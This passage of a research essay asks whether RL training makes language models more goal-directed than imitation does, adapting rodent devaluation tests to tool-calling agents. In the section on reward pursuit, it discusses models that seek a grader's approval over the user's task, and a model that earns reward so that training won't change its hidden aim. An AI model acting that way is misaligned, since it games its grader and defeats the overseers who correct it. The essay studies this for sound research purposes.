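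In a navigation task, a cue told the agent which of two goals to reach, and one goal came up more often. The default policy learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the other network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. In a simulated contingency degradation test, pressing declined more slowly after longer training, because the default policy had come to favour pressing and the agent was penalised for departing from it. Removing the default policy weakened this effect. Manusky and colleagues saw a similar weakening when they silenced the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained mice.

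The default policy copies the agent's full probability distribution over actions, whereas Miller's habit system copies the actions the agent takes. The default policy also has limited complexity and never competes with π for control, because π always selects the action.

The objective closely resembles the one used in RL fine-tuning, with the reference model in place of the default policy. But the reference model's weights stay fixed during training, so it cannot store habits that the policy learns. It is also usually a copy of the same large network, with no pressure to be simple and with access to the whole prompt. The penalty applies only during training, so the reference model cannot make a deployed agent return to an old response, and any habit must be in the agent's trained weights.

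The similarity is a little stronger across several rounds of training. If a developer uses the model from the first round of RL as the reference for a second, the reference contains everything the first round strengthened. Departing from it is then penalized, as it is for an overtrained agent in the simulation, but only until the second round ends.

### A worked case

Suppose the shopping agent has only two answers, a blue kettle and a red one, and the reference model picks each half the time. The grader gives blue a reward of 1 and red a reward of 0, and the weight of the penalty, β, is 0.5. To find the best policy, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

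r(y) − β · [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Since λ is the same for every answer, it follows that

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

The blue kettle gets a weight of 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.69 and the red one gets 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing blue's weight by the sum of the two gives it a probability of 0.88.

Suppose the user repaints her kitchen after training ends. The weights are frozen, so the probability of blue stays at 0.88 whatever blue kettles are now worth, unless the news reaches the model through its prompt or changes its beliefs about the task. If the developer resumed training and ran it to the new optimum, rewarding only red would lower the probability of blue to 0.12, while rewarding both colors equally would return it to 0.5, the reference model's probability.

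Next, a developer trains a second model to imitate a large sample of this agent's purchases. If this model buys blue with probability q, its average loss is −0.88 log q − 0.12 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.88. A perfect imitator therefore behaves just like the RL-trained agent on the training prompts, although it has never received a reward. Any difference in goal-directedness has to show up on other prompts, where neither objective determines what the models do. Their behaviour there depends on how each network generalises, which depends on its starting point and on everything it was trained on.

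Under the same formula, when rewards are 0 or 1 and β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers, as Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. The restricted model gives the correct answers 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Ideal filtered imitation, which trains the model on its own correct answers, therefore leads to the same policy as ideal RL with a very small penalty, provided the grader always scores the same answer in the same way.

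In practice RL tends to miss this target. Dymetman argues that if a network can't represent the restricted model exactly, RL will push it towards a few correct answers as β falls. He compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and close to the target with one that is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the second policy scores better on the objective. This loss of variety is a real difference between RL and imitation, but it doesn't show that RL makes a model more goal-directed, because an agent with only one way of getting a kettle might use it out of habit or because it works.

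### Why a useless response can survive further training

The counterpart of contingency degradation in RL is to make the reward independent of the model's answer and continue training. If the average reward on a prompt is then r̄ whichever answer the model gives, the policy gradient becomes

E[r · ∇ log π(y)] = r̄ · Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = r̄ · Σ ∇π(y) = r̄ · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0.

The third step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The final sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

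In the two-kettle case, suppose the grader flips a coin and ignores the colour. The agent buys blue 88% of the time, and each rewarded blue purchase raises blue's score by 0.12, in units of the learning rate. It buys red 12% of the time, and each rewarded red purchase lowers blue's score by 0.88. The increases and decreases cancel on average, so the probability of buying blue does not tend to change. If the grader instead rewards only red, the increases disappear and the average change in blue's score is 0.12 × (−0.88), or about −0.11.

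A model that keeps buying blue under random rewards therefore isn't necessarily habitual, because the basic update predicts that a model that chose blue for its consequences would persist too. A rat may stop pressing because pressing takes effort. A penalty for each purchase would have a similar effect in RL, since the net reward would again depend on the answer.

Real training departs from this average because, with a finite sample, the increases and decreases don't cancel exactly and the policy drifts at random. A penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In the two-kettle case, once the rewards are equal, this penalty eventually returns the probability of choosing blue to 0.5. That would look like extinction in a graph of purchases, but it would happen at the same rate whether or not the model had detected that its choices no longer affected the reward. If the reference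 model already favoured blue, the penalty would preserve that preference.

GRPO differs again because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If every answer earns a 1, as in a box full of free pellets, the model has nothing to learn from. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that with coin-flip rewards the adjusted reward averages zero, but finds that the policy changes anyway. GRPO limits, or "clips", how far one update can move a probability, and under random rewards this clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable. A response that was already dominant could therefore become more likely even after it no longer affects the reward.

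SFT has no reward to disconnect. If the developer continues training on examples of people buying blue, the model continues to buy blue.

### When training favours attention to the goal

Because the user has so far always wanted blue, a policy that reads her profile and one that ignores it score equally well. In the two-kettle case, both can reach a total of 0.72, which is an expected reward of 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.16.

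Reading the profile becomes worthwhile if half of the users want red and the grader rewards whichever colour the profile calls for. A policy that reads the profile still reaches 0.72. A policy that ignores it gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever it buys, so its best total is 0.5, which it reaches by staying at the reference model and avoiding the penalty.

The same holds for imitation. If the examples come from the agent that reads profiles, a model that also reads them can reach an average loss of 0.37, while one that ignores them can do no better than 0.69. Both objectives therefore favour sensitivity to the user's goal when goals vary across the training tasks, but not when the goal is fixed. An RL-trained model might still end up more goal-directed if RL typically covers more varied goals, but the variety would then be the cause.

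Varied goals also favour knowledge of what each action does. Suppose button A delivers a blue kettle with probability p and otherwise nothing, while button B always delivers a voucher. For a user who values the kettle at 1 and the voucher at v, button A is better when p is greater than v. An agent that chooses correctly for every v must switch from A to B exactly at v = p. An observer can therefore recover p from the agent's choices alone, so the agent's policy contains this fact about how the shop works. This holds for any training method that produces such an agent.

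The argument requires both a wide range of goals and nearly perfect choices. If users in training value the voucher only at 0.2 or 0.9, correct choices show only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and an agent that had memorised one answer for each value would do equally well. Memorising becomes harder as the number of goals grows. Three products with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations, and a network that has seen only some of them will do better on the rest if it has represented the probabilities. This gives a reason to expect prediction but doesn't prove that it occurs.

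In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove more specific results for a simple kind of planning, in which the model receives a starting point and a target in a network of places and has to write a valid route between them. The main experiments used 100 places and a small one-layer transformer. SFT used ten random routes for each of about a fifth of the possible start-target pairs, and the test used pairs the model had never seen. The proofs mostly assume that the model chooses its next step based only on its current position and the target, which was roughly true of the trained networks.

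Under that assumption, SFT reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If seven out of ten training routes from a place to a target continue through place k, the model gives k a probability of 0.7. If the data contain no example of that place with that target, the optimal solution can predict anything there. Even if the model has seen one route from A to B and another from B to C, the objective doesn't require it to infer that C can be reached from A.

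Wang and colleagues prove that, with 0/1 rewards and no penalty, a policy-gradient step is a step of imitating the model's own successes. RL has an advantage because the model explores and finds correct routes that were missing from the original data. In their experiments, accuracy on new pairs rose under RL and fell when the model trained for longer on the old routes. The comparison does not separate the effect of reward from the effect of fresh data, since a model that imitated the newly found routes would have learned the same things.

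RL also reduced the variety of the model's routes. Without a penalty, the model eventually produced only one route per pair, and once variety had fallen, further training made it worse on new pairs. So more RL does not always improve generalisation to new goals, and an experiment that compares only the final models could miss a period when the RL-trained model was more flexible.

The most surprising of the theorems concerns Q-learning, the textbook model-free algorithm whose update rule appears above. When only a complete valid route earned a reward, Q-learning failed almost completely. When the model gained a point for reaching the target and lost one for each impossible step, and continued to try every option, its scores settled at

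score(next step) = (1 if the step is possible) + (1 if the target can be reached from there) − 1.

The trained model's weights encode which places are connected and which targets can be reached from each place, even though the algorithm stores no map. The model combines these two kinds of information to generalise to new targets. This is a clear case of model-free training producing knowledge of consequences, though the network is far simpler than a language model and developers seldom use the algorithm to train language models.

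That knowledge is limited, however, because it consists of stored answers about whether a target can be reached from a given place, like entries in the successor representation. Closing a road would make some of these answers wrong until further training. The experiments changed the targets but kept the roads, so they resemble a change of goal more than a change in the effects of actions.

### Does RL make models pursue reward?

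These results concern sensitivity to a goal written in the prompt. Researchers also dispute whether RL makes a model pursue the reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it generally won't. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward over completing the task when it can have only one. His claim covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the main RL algorithms used to train language models.

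His central example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the weights so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. Before the press, the robot's network was detecting rubbish and moving its arm, so the update strengthens the computations that do those things. Concern for the button never contributed to a rewarded action, so the update doesn't create it. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it therefore has no reason to seize it. An intelligent robot that cares about clearing rubbish might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

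Turner disputes the common reply that RL, by selecting for high reward, should produce agents that want it, since the same argument would apply to anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that aim at it. Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy, but only if the agent explores far more widely than a real one could.

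None of this implies that RL produces habits. The robot might react by reflex when it sees rubbish, or it might plan how to get the room clean. Of the three outcomes a model might act for, Turner denies that the grader's approval will be the main one, but leaves open whether the model acts for the task, for some aim of its own or for no outcome at all.

His argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. It assumes that thoughts about reward are absent when training begins, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and scoring. If it sometimes reasons about how the grader will judge an answer, and those attempts succeed more often, RL will strengthen that reasoning along with the answer. In the essay, he says he has not analysed the case of language models. He also allows that training on many kinds of task could strengthen thoughts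 about reward, since these might help on every task, while a task-specific skill helps only in its own setting.

An alternative to both positions treats training as selection among dispositions. Any disposition that earns a model reward gains influence over its behaviour, whether it is a habit, a concern for the task or a concern for the score. Several very different models can then reach the maximum reward. One aims for the reward itself. Another aims for some later outcome and earns reward so that training won't change this aim. A third has many habits that together cover every training task. Because these models all earn the same reward, which one training produces also depends on what the model was like before training and on which dispositions a network learns most easily.

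Selection favours agents that aim for the grader's approval over agents that aim to do the user's task wherever the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards the wrong kettle in 5% of tasks, an agent that acts only for the user loses reward in those tasks that an approval-seeking agent would get. With a perfect grader, the two aims earn the same reward.

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in one attempt out of a thousand, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 50% of the others. Let the share of attempts with grader-focused reasoning, p, and the success rate of the other attempts each be a logistic function of its own weight. The gradient of the overall success rate with respect to the weight that sets p is then 0.3 · p · (1 − p), or about 0.0003. The gradient with respect to the other weight is about 0.5 · 0.5, or 0.25, which is more than 800 times larger. On a single task, ordinary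 attempts would therefore come to succeed as often as attempts with grader-focused reasoning long before such reasoning became common.

Training on many tasks can change this balance. If reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between tasks and ordinary skills don't transfer at all, every task adds its 0.0003 to the same shared weight. At roughly 830 tasks, the combined push towards reasoning about the grader equals the push on each separate skill. That number means little, because it depends on invented starting values and the assumption of perfect transfer. If ordinary skills transfer equally well, or if reasoning about the grader brings no extra success, adding tasks gives reasoning about the grader no advantage.

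## How the two tests can be run on language models

Theory does not settle whether reward makes a model act for outcomes, so answering the question requires tests on trained models. No published study appears to have run the full devaluation test on copies of one model that differ only in whether they learned by imitation or from reward. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into text games for language models, including a chamber with two levers, but none of the nine devalues an outcome or breaks the link between an action and its outcome. Still, much of what the experiment needs already exists in tests on people and in recent work on small models.

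### Translating the lever box

The cue becomes the text of the prompt, and the action becomes a tool call, which can be as short as one token. The outcome is harder to translate. For a rat, the pellet is both what the lever delivers and what rewards the press. In RL, the score usually doesn't appear in the model's input and is used only to update its weights. The outcome therefore has to be an event within the task, such as a delivery, and its value is what that event contributes to the score or to the user's purpose.

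A rat keeps learning during the test, so the experimenter withholds the food. A language model's weights stay fixed unless someone resumes training, but the model can still learn from its prompt. If a tool result marked an unwanted delivery "returned, no credit", the model's next call might reflect only that note. An extinction test for a model therefore needs frozen weights and hidden tool results. It doesn't need many trials, because researchers can read answer probabilities directly from the model's output instead of sampling. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, did this for every possible answer after training copies of a small model on a two-turn button game.

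Overtraining is difficult to reproduce, because a model that has mastered its task may have nothing left to learn from. *ExTra* (2026) proves that GRPO's reward-driven gradient is zero once every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward. Random noise in the rewards doesn't help if the answers are identical, because the adjusted rewards sum to zero and their effects on that answer cancel. Ten thousand more updates could leave a copy in this state almost unchanged. The basic policy gradient avoids this problem because it uses raw rewards, so each success gets the same push as an example answer does in SFT, but that push also shrinks as the answer becomes more certain. An experimenter should therefore report how many rewarded calls each copy made and how far its weights moved, as well as the number of updates.

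### A storeroom with two tools

Suppose a model runs the storeroom of a café. Each prompt places it at the north or south hatch, and it answers A or B to call a tool, or W to wait. At the north hatch, tool A brings a crate of tea nine times out of ten. At the south hatch, tool B brings a crate of coffee just as often. The other tool at each hatch does nothing. Each crate that reaches its shelf earns 1 point and each call deducts 0.1, so the right call earns 0.8 on average and waiting earns 0. If tea becomes worthless, calling for it loses 0.1. Without this deduction, a model would have no reason to stop calling for tea. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) likewise charged human participants one cent per choice in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*.

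The hatch prompts should not mention tea or coffee, or a model could read what each tool brings from the prompt instead of remembering it. But ordinary training might never teach the model what each tool brings. Developers usually train a model only on the tokens it writes, not on what its tools return. In a task with a single call, nothing the model writes depends on which crate arrives, so neither imitation nor reward would teach it that A brings tea. Both the imitation-trained and the reward-trained copies could then fail the devaluation test because they hadn't learned which tool brings which drink.

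One solution is to teach the starting model what each tool delivers before copying it, then refresh that knowledge in every copy with identical supervised updates. Schulz used this kind of "rehearsal update" to preserve an earlier skill while copies received different reward training. With this design, the experiment measures whether training leads a model to use what it knows. To test whether training also makes a model learn what the tools deliver, the experimenter would leave out the rehearsal updates and use tasks that can't be solved without that knowledge.

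The experiment needs four kinds of copy, all from one starting checkpoint.

| Copy | Whose answers it learns from | What changes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Nobody's | Nothing beyond the shared lessons about deliveries |
| SFT on expert transcripts | A script that always makes the right call | Imitation |
| Matched clone | The finished reward-trained copy | Imitation |
| Outcome-based RL | Its own | The score of each answer |

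Comparing RL with SFT on expert transcripts measures their overall difference, but it mixes the effect of reward with the effect of training on different answers. The matched clone helps separate these effects because it learns by imitating the RL copy's answers. It should imitate a large sample of the answers the RL copy gives after training, including its mistakes, because with plain 0/1 rewards, a clone that imitated only the successes as the RL copy produced them during training would receive essentially the same updates.

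Testing the starting model as well shows what the training added or removed. In Bugaud's two-lever chamber, one model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in every trial with its weights unchanged, using only the rewards and observations in its prompt. A model like this might pass a devaluation test before fine-tuning, and the experiment would then compare how well each kind of training preserves that ability. Bugaud's prompt would not suit such a test, however, because it also included advice to repeat whatever had earned a positive reward.

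The experimenter trains the SFT, clone and RL copies both briefly and at length, and matches their performance before the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goals. Equally accurate copies can still differ in how certain they are, which affects the test. Suppose bad news about tea lowers the log-odds of calling for it, log[p/(1 − p)], by 2 in two copies. A copy that called with probability 0.90 falls to 0.55, while one that called with probability 0.999 falls only to 0.993. The second copy looks habitual, though the news changed both copies' log-odds equally. The experimenter should therefore match the copies' probabilities, by choosing suitable checkpoints or using a penalty that stops the RL copy from becoming too certain, and should also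 report changes in log-odds.

### The obedience problem

The easiest way to devalue tea is to tell the model that users no longer want it. The instruction "Stop using tool A" would test only obedience. The statement "We no longer want tea" is better, but a model trained to please its users may treat any complaint as a request to stop whatever it has been doing.

Instructions about behaviour can have much stronger effects than information about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Excluding ties, blind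 judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do well, the text won 76.8% of the time.

The result suggests that asking a model whether it still wants tea is a poor way to check that devaluation has worked. It doesn't show that outcomes have no effect on trained tool calls, because these were writing tasks and the models had not been trained to earn the outcomes on offer. An announcement that hints at what to do could also produce a large effect, even if the model's choice didn't depend on the outcome.

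The remedy is to change the outcome's value without naming the action, which Gillan and colleagues did with a quota. Ninety people played two interleaved games, one for gold coins and one for silver, knowing that each kind went into a container of limited size. After 200 choices, the experimenters told them in a message that one container was full, so further coins of that colour would add nothing to their pay. Participants could not see the results of their choices after the message. The experimenters had begun hiding the results four trials earlier so that people would not confuse the two changes.

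In the storeroom, the message could be "The tea shelf is full, and crates that do not fit go back to the supplier." The model then has to work out that tool A brings tea, that this tea will not reach a shelf, and that calling the tool will lose 0.1 and gain nothing.

Even with a quota, a participant can sometimes pass the devaluation test without using what they learned about individual choices. In Gillan and colleagues' first experiment, a coloured border showed which coin each game paid, so participants could simply skip the game that paid the devalued coin. A second experiment, with 95 new people, put both coins in one game, so participants had to use the links they had learned between pictures and coins to know which choice to avoid. In both experiments, people whose earlier choices took account of the game's structure were more sensitive to devaluation. The storeroom prompt would allow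 the same shortcut as the first experiment if it called the north hatch "the tea hatch".

The model might also stop simply because it sees the word "full". To check this, the experimenter can add a message that keeps the word but raises the value of tea: "The tea shelf is full, and a neighbour pays double for every extra crate." A model that acts for the outcome should keep calling the tea tool, while one that responds to the word should stop. A notice that the sugar shelf is full should not change the model's use of either tool.

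Researchers have already written prompts that change the value of an outcome without naming the choice it affects. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) includes one in which a visitor can go from a lobby through room 1 to a chest with $10, or through room 2 to a chest with $50. The visitor later starts in a room beyond room 1 and finds that the first chest now holds $100. The best choice from the lobby is now room 1, though the new text mentions neither room 1 nor room 2. However, the prompt contains the entire layout, and the model hasn't been trained to choose room 2. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can plan from text, but not that a trained response changes when its outcome loses value.

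### Devaluing without a message

A quota message affects both the user's purpose and the score, because tea that cannot reach the shelf doesn't help anyone or earn credit. Another method changes only what the model believes about the score. Researchers at OpenAI trained models on synthetic documents to instill beliefs about a grader's preferences. In the storeroom, such documents could describe a grader that no longer gives credit for tea, while the café still wants it. If the model then made fewer calls, that would suggest that its goal is the grader's approval.

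This method keeps the announcement out of the test prompt, but the copies may not learn equally well from the documents. Schulz found that copies with different reward histories learned a new task at different speeds, even though he reset the optimiser (the program that computes the weight updates) and standardised the scale of the weights. The same number of documents could therefore devalue tea more in one copy than in another, so the experimenter has to measure the resulting belief and match it across copies. The experimenter should also train control copies on similar documents about coffee, to measure how much the extra training affects calls in general.

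The experimenter can also devalue tea in a separate phase in which it earns zero reward. Letting the model keep calling tool A during this phase fails in one of two ways. If every sampled answer calls A, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from GRPO. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual loss and accuracy curves do not reveal this failure. If some answers are W, waiting earns more than calling, so training directly lowers the probability of A. This would be like making the rat ill after each press, and the model could stop calling A without remembering that A brings tea.

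Removing both tools during this phase would match the rat experiment more closely. Crates of tea and coffee stand at the door, and the model chooses one to shelve. Shelving coffee earns a reward of 1 and shelving tea earns 0. If the model chooses coffee in four of eight sampled answers, the average reward is 0.5. This gives GRPO a training signal, because the adjusted reward is +0.5 for coffee and −0.5 for tea, before any rescaling. The model never calls tool A in this phase, so the training cannot penalise those calls directly. If the model later calls A less often than B, it has probably connected tool A with tea and tea with its new value.

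Every copy should go through the same devaluation phase, including those that learned their calls by imitation. Otherwise the experiment would compare two methods of devaluation as well as two methods of training. The safest plan is to use both the quota message and the devaluation phase. The message leaves the weights unchanged, but a model may simply obey it. The phase avoids this problem because it announces nothing, though it can affect some copies more than others. If SFT and RL copies differed under both methods, the difference would be hard to attribute to the weakness of either one.

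Whatever the method, the experimenter has to check that tea has lost its value and that the model still knows which tool brings it. To check the value of their coins, Gillan and colleagues gave participants four seconds after the message to collect free ones. On average, participants took 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. A model can choose between crates at the door, which reveals more than asking about its preferences. After the phase at the door, the crates should be somewhere new, since the model has just practised that choice. The experimenter can test whether the model knows which tool brings tea by asking it in fresh prompts, so that its answers can't influence the main test.

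### Changing what a call achieves

For contingency degradation, the experimenter can show free deliveries in the prompt. For example, a log might cover 40 minutes at the north hatch, with tea arriving in 18 of the 20 minutes with a call and 18 of the 20 without one. ΔP has then fallen from 0.9 to zero. Waiting now earns 0.9 on average and calling earns 0.8. The log should contain equal numbers of calls and waits in mixed order, because a language model may continue a long run of calls.

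Some models misread records of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The correct effectiveness rating was 0 out of 100, but the average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, and the researchers acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. But the small models that academic groups can afford to retrain may make similar mistakes. A copy may keep calling tool A because it wrongly predicts that calls still increase deliveries. The experimenter should therefore first ask each copy how often tea arrives with and without a call.

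The test gives a clearer result if calling is harmful. If each call delayed the next free delivery, as pressing did for the mice that Manusky and colleagues trained, a model that kept calling would lose tea as well as the fee. A prompt can also describe a change in the surroundings. In another prompt by Momennejad and colleagues, the doors beyond the first two rooms swap destinations, so the best choice in the lobby changes even though the chests hold the same amounts.

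The alternative is to change how rewards depend on answers during further training, for instance by giving a copy the rewards that another copy earned. This resembles the rat's experience more closely than reading a log does. But the basic update doesn't, on average, weaken a call that no longer affects the reward, so the call needs a penalty. Schulz put a penalty of 0.2 on one of the answers in his game for this reason. SFT also has no rewards to reassign, so the experimenter would have to put all the copies through the same reward phase to compare them. Differences in how quickly they learn could then be mistaken for differences in how goal-directed they already were. Free deliveries in the prompt are therefore better for comparing finished copies, but reassigning rewards is the better way to study how a reward history affects later learning.

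### Telling habit from ignorance

A model that keeps requesting tea after tea has become worthless may have a strong habit or a weak grasp of what the request brings. Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment to separate these explanations, because they want to know whether compulsive behaviour, such as that in OCD, comes from excessive habit or weak goal-directed control. Two identical copies of an agent learn from reward how to respond to cues, but one gets far more training. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by announcing the change or by cutting the reward to zero without notice in a separate phase. Each copy chooses without feedback, answers questions about which response earns which outcome, and chooses again after the experimenter disables the part of the network that links cues directly to responses.

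The two explanations make different predictions for an agent that keeps responding for devalued outcomes.

| Explanation | Brief or extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar insensitivity after both | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |
| Excessive habit | Insensitivity only after extended training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |

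The first two predictions concern behaviour, and a model trained on human text could match them by imitating descriptions of people whose old habits persist after long practice. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which doesn't get the fine-tuning but reads the training history in its prompt. If the told copy also keeps responding after reading about extended training, the trained copy's persistence doesn't show that training had any effect a description couldn't produce.

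If the told copy adapts while the trained copy persists, the training probably added something. This holds only if the told copy has already used such a description successfully on a separate task, because a small model may be unable to use one. Even then the evidence is limited, since reading about a history and training on it can have different effects. Schulz and Scheuber also recommend asking models from other developers to predict the behavioural results in advance. If those models predict a result correctly from text alone, it can't count in favour of either explanation.

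Silencing leaves the prompt unchanged, so extrapolation from text cannot explain its effect. But it requires a pathway for habits that the experimenter can switch off separately, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have such distinct parts. Without them, the most informative column of the table cannot be filled in. Schulz and Scheuber describe the plan as "a design that has not been run".

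The plan also lacks an imitation-trained copy, because Schulz and Scheuber are comparing explanations of compulsivity, not training methods. Running it with the SFT, clone and RL copies would fill that gap. The told copy for SFT could read the expert transcripts, and the one for RL could read a record of answers and scores. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes comparing supervised and reward training on one model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The experiment would raise the value of completing a task beyond the range used in training and check whether the model still follows a rule. This would test how the model responds when an incentive grows, not when an outcome loses its value, and it too is still a proposal.

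### A hypothetical result

Suppose the experimenter trains SFT and RL copies of the storeroom model until each makes the right call at either hatch with probability 0.88. Both copies then receive a message that the tea shelf is full. The following numbers are invented.

| Copy | Calls for coffee, still valued | Calls for tea, devalued | Devaluation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert transcripts | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
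| Outcome-based RL | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The devaluation effect is the probability of the valued call minus that of the devalued call. It is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08 for SFT and 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 for RL, a difference of 0.40. Subtracting one probability from the other within each copy removes the effect of any general reluctance to use tools after the message. The experimenter would repeat the test with coffee devalued, and with the letters A and B exchanged, to rule out an effect specific to tea.

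The difference alone does not show that reward was responsible. If the matched clone still called for tea with probability 0.78, its effect would be 0.10, which would suggest that the RL copy's larger effect came from the way it learned. If the clone called for tea with probability 0.42, its effect would be 0.46, and imitating the RL copy's answers would have produced nearly all of the benefit. The SFT copy's 0.80 is also ambiguous. If the copy couldn't say which tool brings tea, it would have failed because it didn't know. If it could, and it had adapted well after brief training, habit would be a more likely explanation.

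Sampling 10,000 answers in each of the four cells would estimate the difference of 0.40 to within about 0.015, with 95% confidence. That interval applies only to these two copies. Another pair of training runs, with different random samples and a different order of examples, might give 0.10 or −0.20. The claim is about what the two training methods tend to produce, so each independent training run counts as one observation. Sampling more answers from the same copy doesn't increase the number of runs, just as recording more presses from one rat doesn't increase the number of rats. Sampling also isn't necessary, because the experimenter can read a copy's probabilities exactly.

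Suppose eight pairs of runs give differences of 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.38, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.18. Their average is again 0.40, but the 95% interval now runs from about 0.28 to 0.52. All eight differences are positive. If neither method had an advantage and each sign were equally likely, all eight would have the same sign with probability 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. With five pairs, this probability could not be lower than 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, however large the differences were.

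Schulz treats each pair of copies as one observation for the same reason. When he compares several starting checkpoints, he counts each checkpoint once, because all the copies made from it share its peculiarities. Eight pairs from one checkpoint can establish a result only for that checkpoint. The experimenter should also report every run separately, because the runs could split into two clusters, and the average would then describe few of them. This happened in Gillan and colleagues' first experiment, where some people ignored the devaluation and others adapted completely.

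### Answering without written reasoning

People who can override a habit when they have time may fall back on it when they must answer quickly. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, had 73 people learn which keys to press at different places in a maze, with either 200 or 600 practice trials. A second version of the maze then reversed two of the keys. When the two versions alternated, the group with more practice showed a stronger bias towards the old keys in responses made between half a second and one second, but the groups no longer differed reliably after two and a half seconds. Oh and Collins excluded about half the participants, many for careless or strategic key pressing, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

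A language model can use written reasoning in a similar way. It might start with a strong tendency to call tool A, then write that the shelf is full and decide to wait. The experimenter should therefore also run the devaluation test with the model answering immediately. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which proposes experiments on states resembling pleasure and displeasure, suggests having models choose between buttons either with no intermediate text or after fixed dummy text. The dummy text is a useful control because it gives the network extra tokens to process without letting the model write down its plan.

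If the SFT copy calls for worthless tea only when it has to answer immediately or after dummy text, it has a habit that written reasoning can override. If the RL copy's advantage disappears under the same two conditions, the advantage depended on its reasoning. A copy that still calls for the tea after reasoning may not know what A brings, or may fail to use what it knows. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of the second failure, in which a model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe and then put one in a drawer.

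Making a model answer immediately is only partly like time pressure, because the model loses its written reasoning but still uses its whole network. Written reasoning can also hurt performance. In Bugaud's games, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning lowered one model's success rate from 47% to 32%, though with only 15 trials per game. If the RL copy learned to reason before every call while the SFT copy was trained on answers without reasoning, an immediate answer would be unfamiliar only to the RL copy, and suppressing its reasoning could make its behaviour look habitual. All the copies should therefore practise both formats in the same proportions during training.

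## Experiments that change the task after training

Several groups have trained an agent on one task and then changed the task, which is close to the storeroom experiment. The simplest way is to edit the user's request. Suppose a shopping agent always clicked "blue" on a particular kettle page during training. The experimenter changes the requested color from blue to red but keeps the page and the history of earlier clicks the same. Clicking "blue" still selects a blue kettle, but that kettle is now worthless, much as the pellets were to the poisoned rats.

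Unlike a quota message, though, the edited request states the new goal outright, so an agent could pass by matching "red" in the request to "red" on the page. Switching to red is therefore only weak evidence that an agent chooses actions for their outcomes. Sticking with blue is more informative, because the agent has repeated the old action despite a much clearer hint than a devaluation test gives, although it may have misunderstood the request rather than acted out of habit.

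### Acting without any task

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* begins with an extreme case in which the agent has no goal. The researchers collected 400 situations from the middle of real runs in the text environments ALFWorld (moving household objects), ScienceWorld (carrying out science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" and kept the rest of the context, including the agent's earlier actions. Five models each responded ten times to every situation and could either act or ask the user a question. The table gives the share of responses in which each model acted.

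| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

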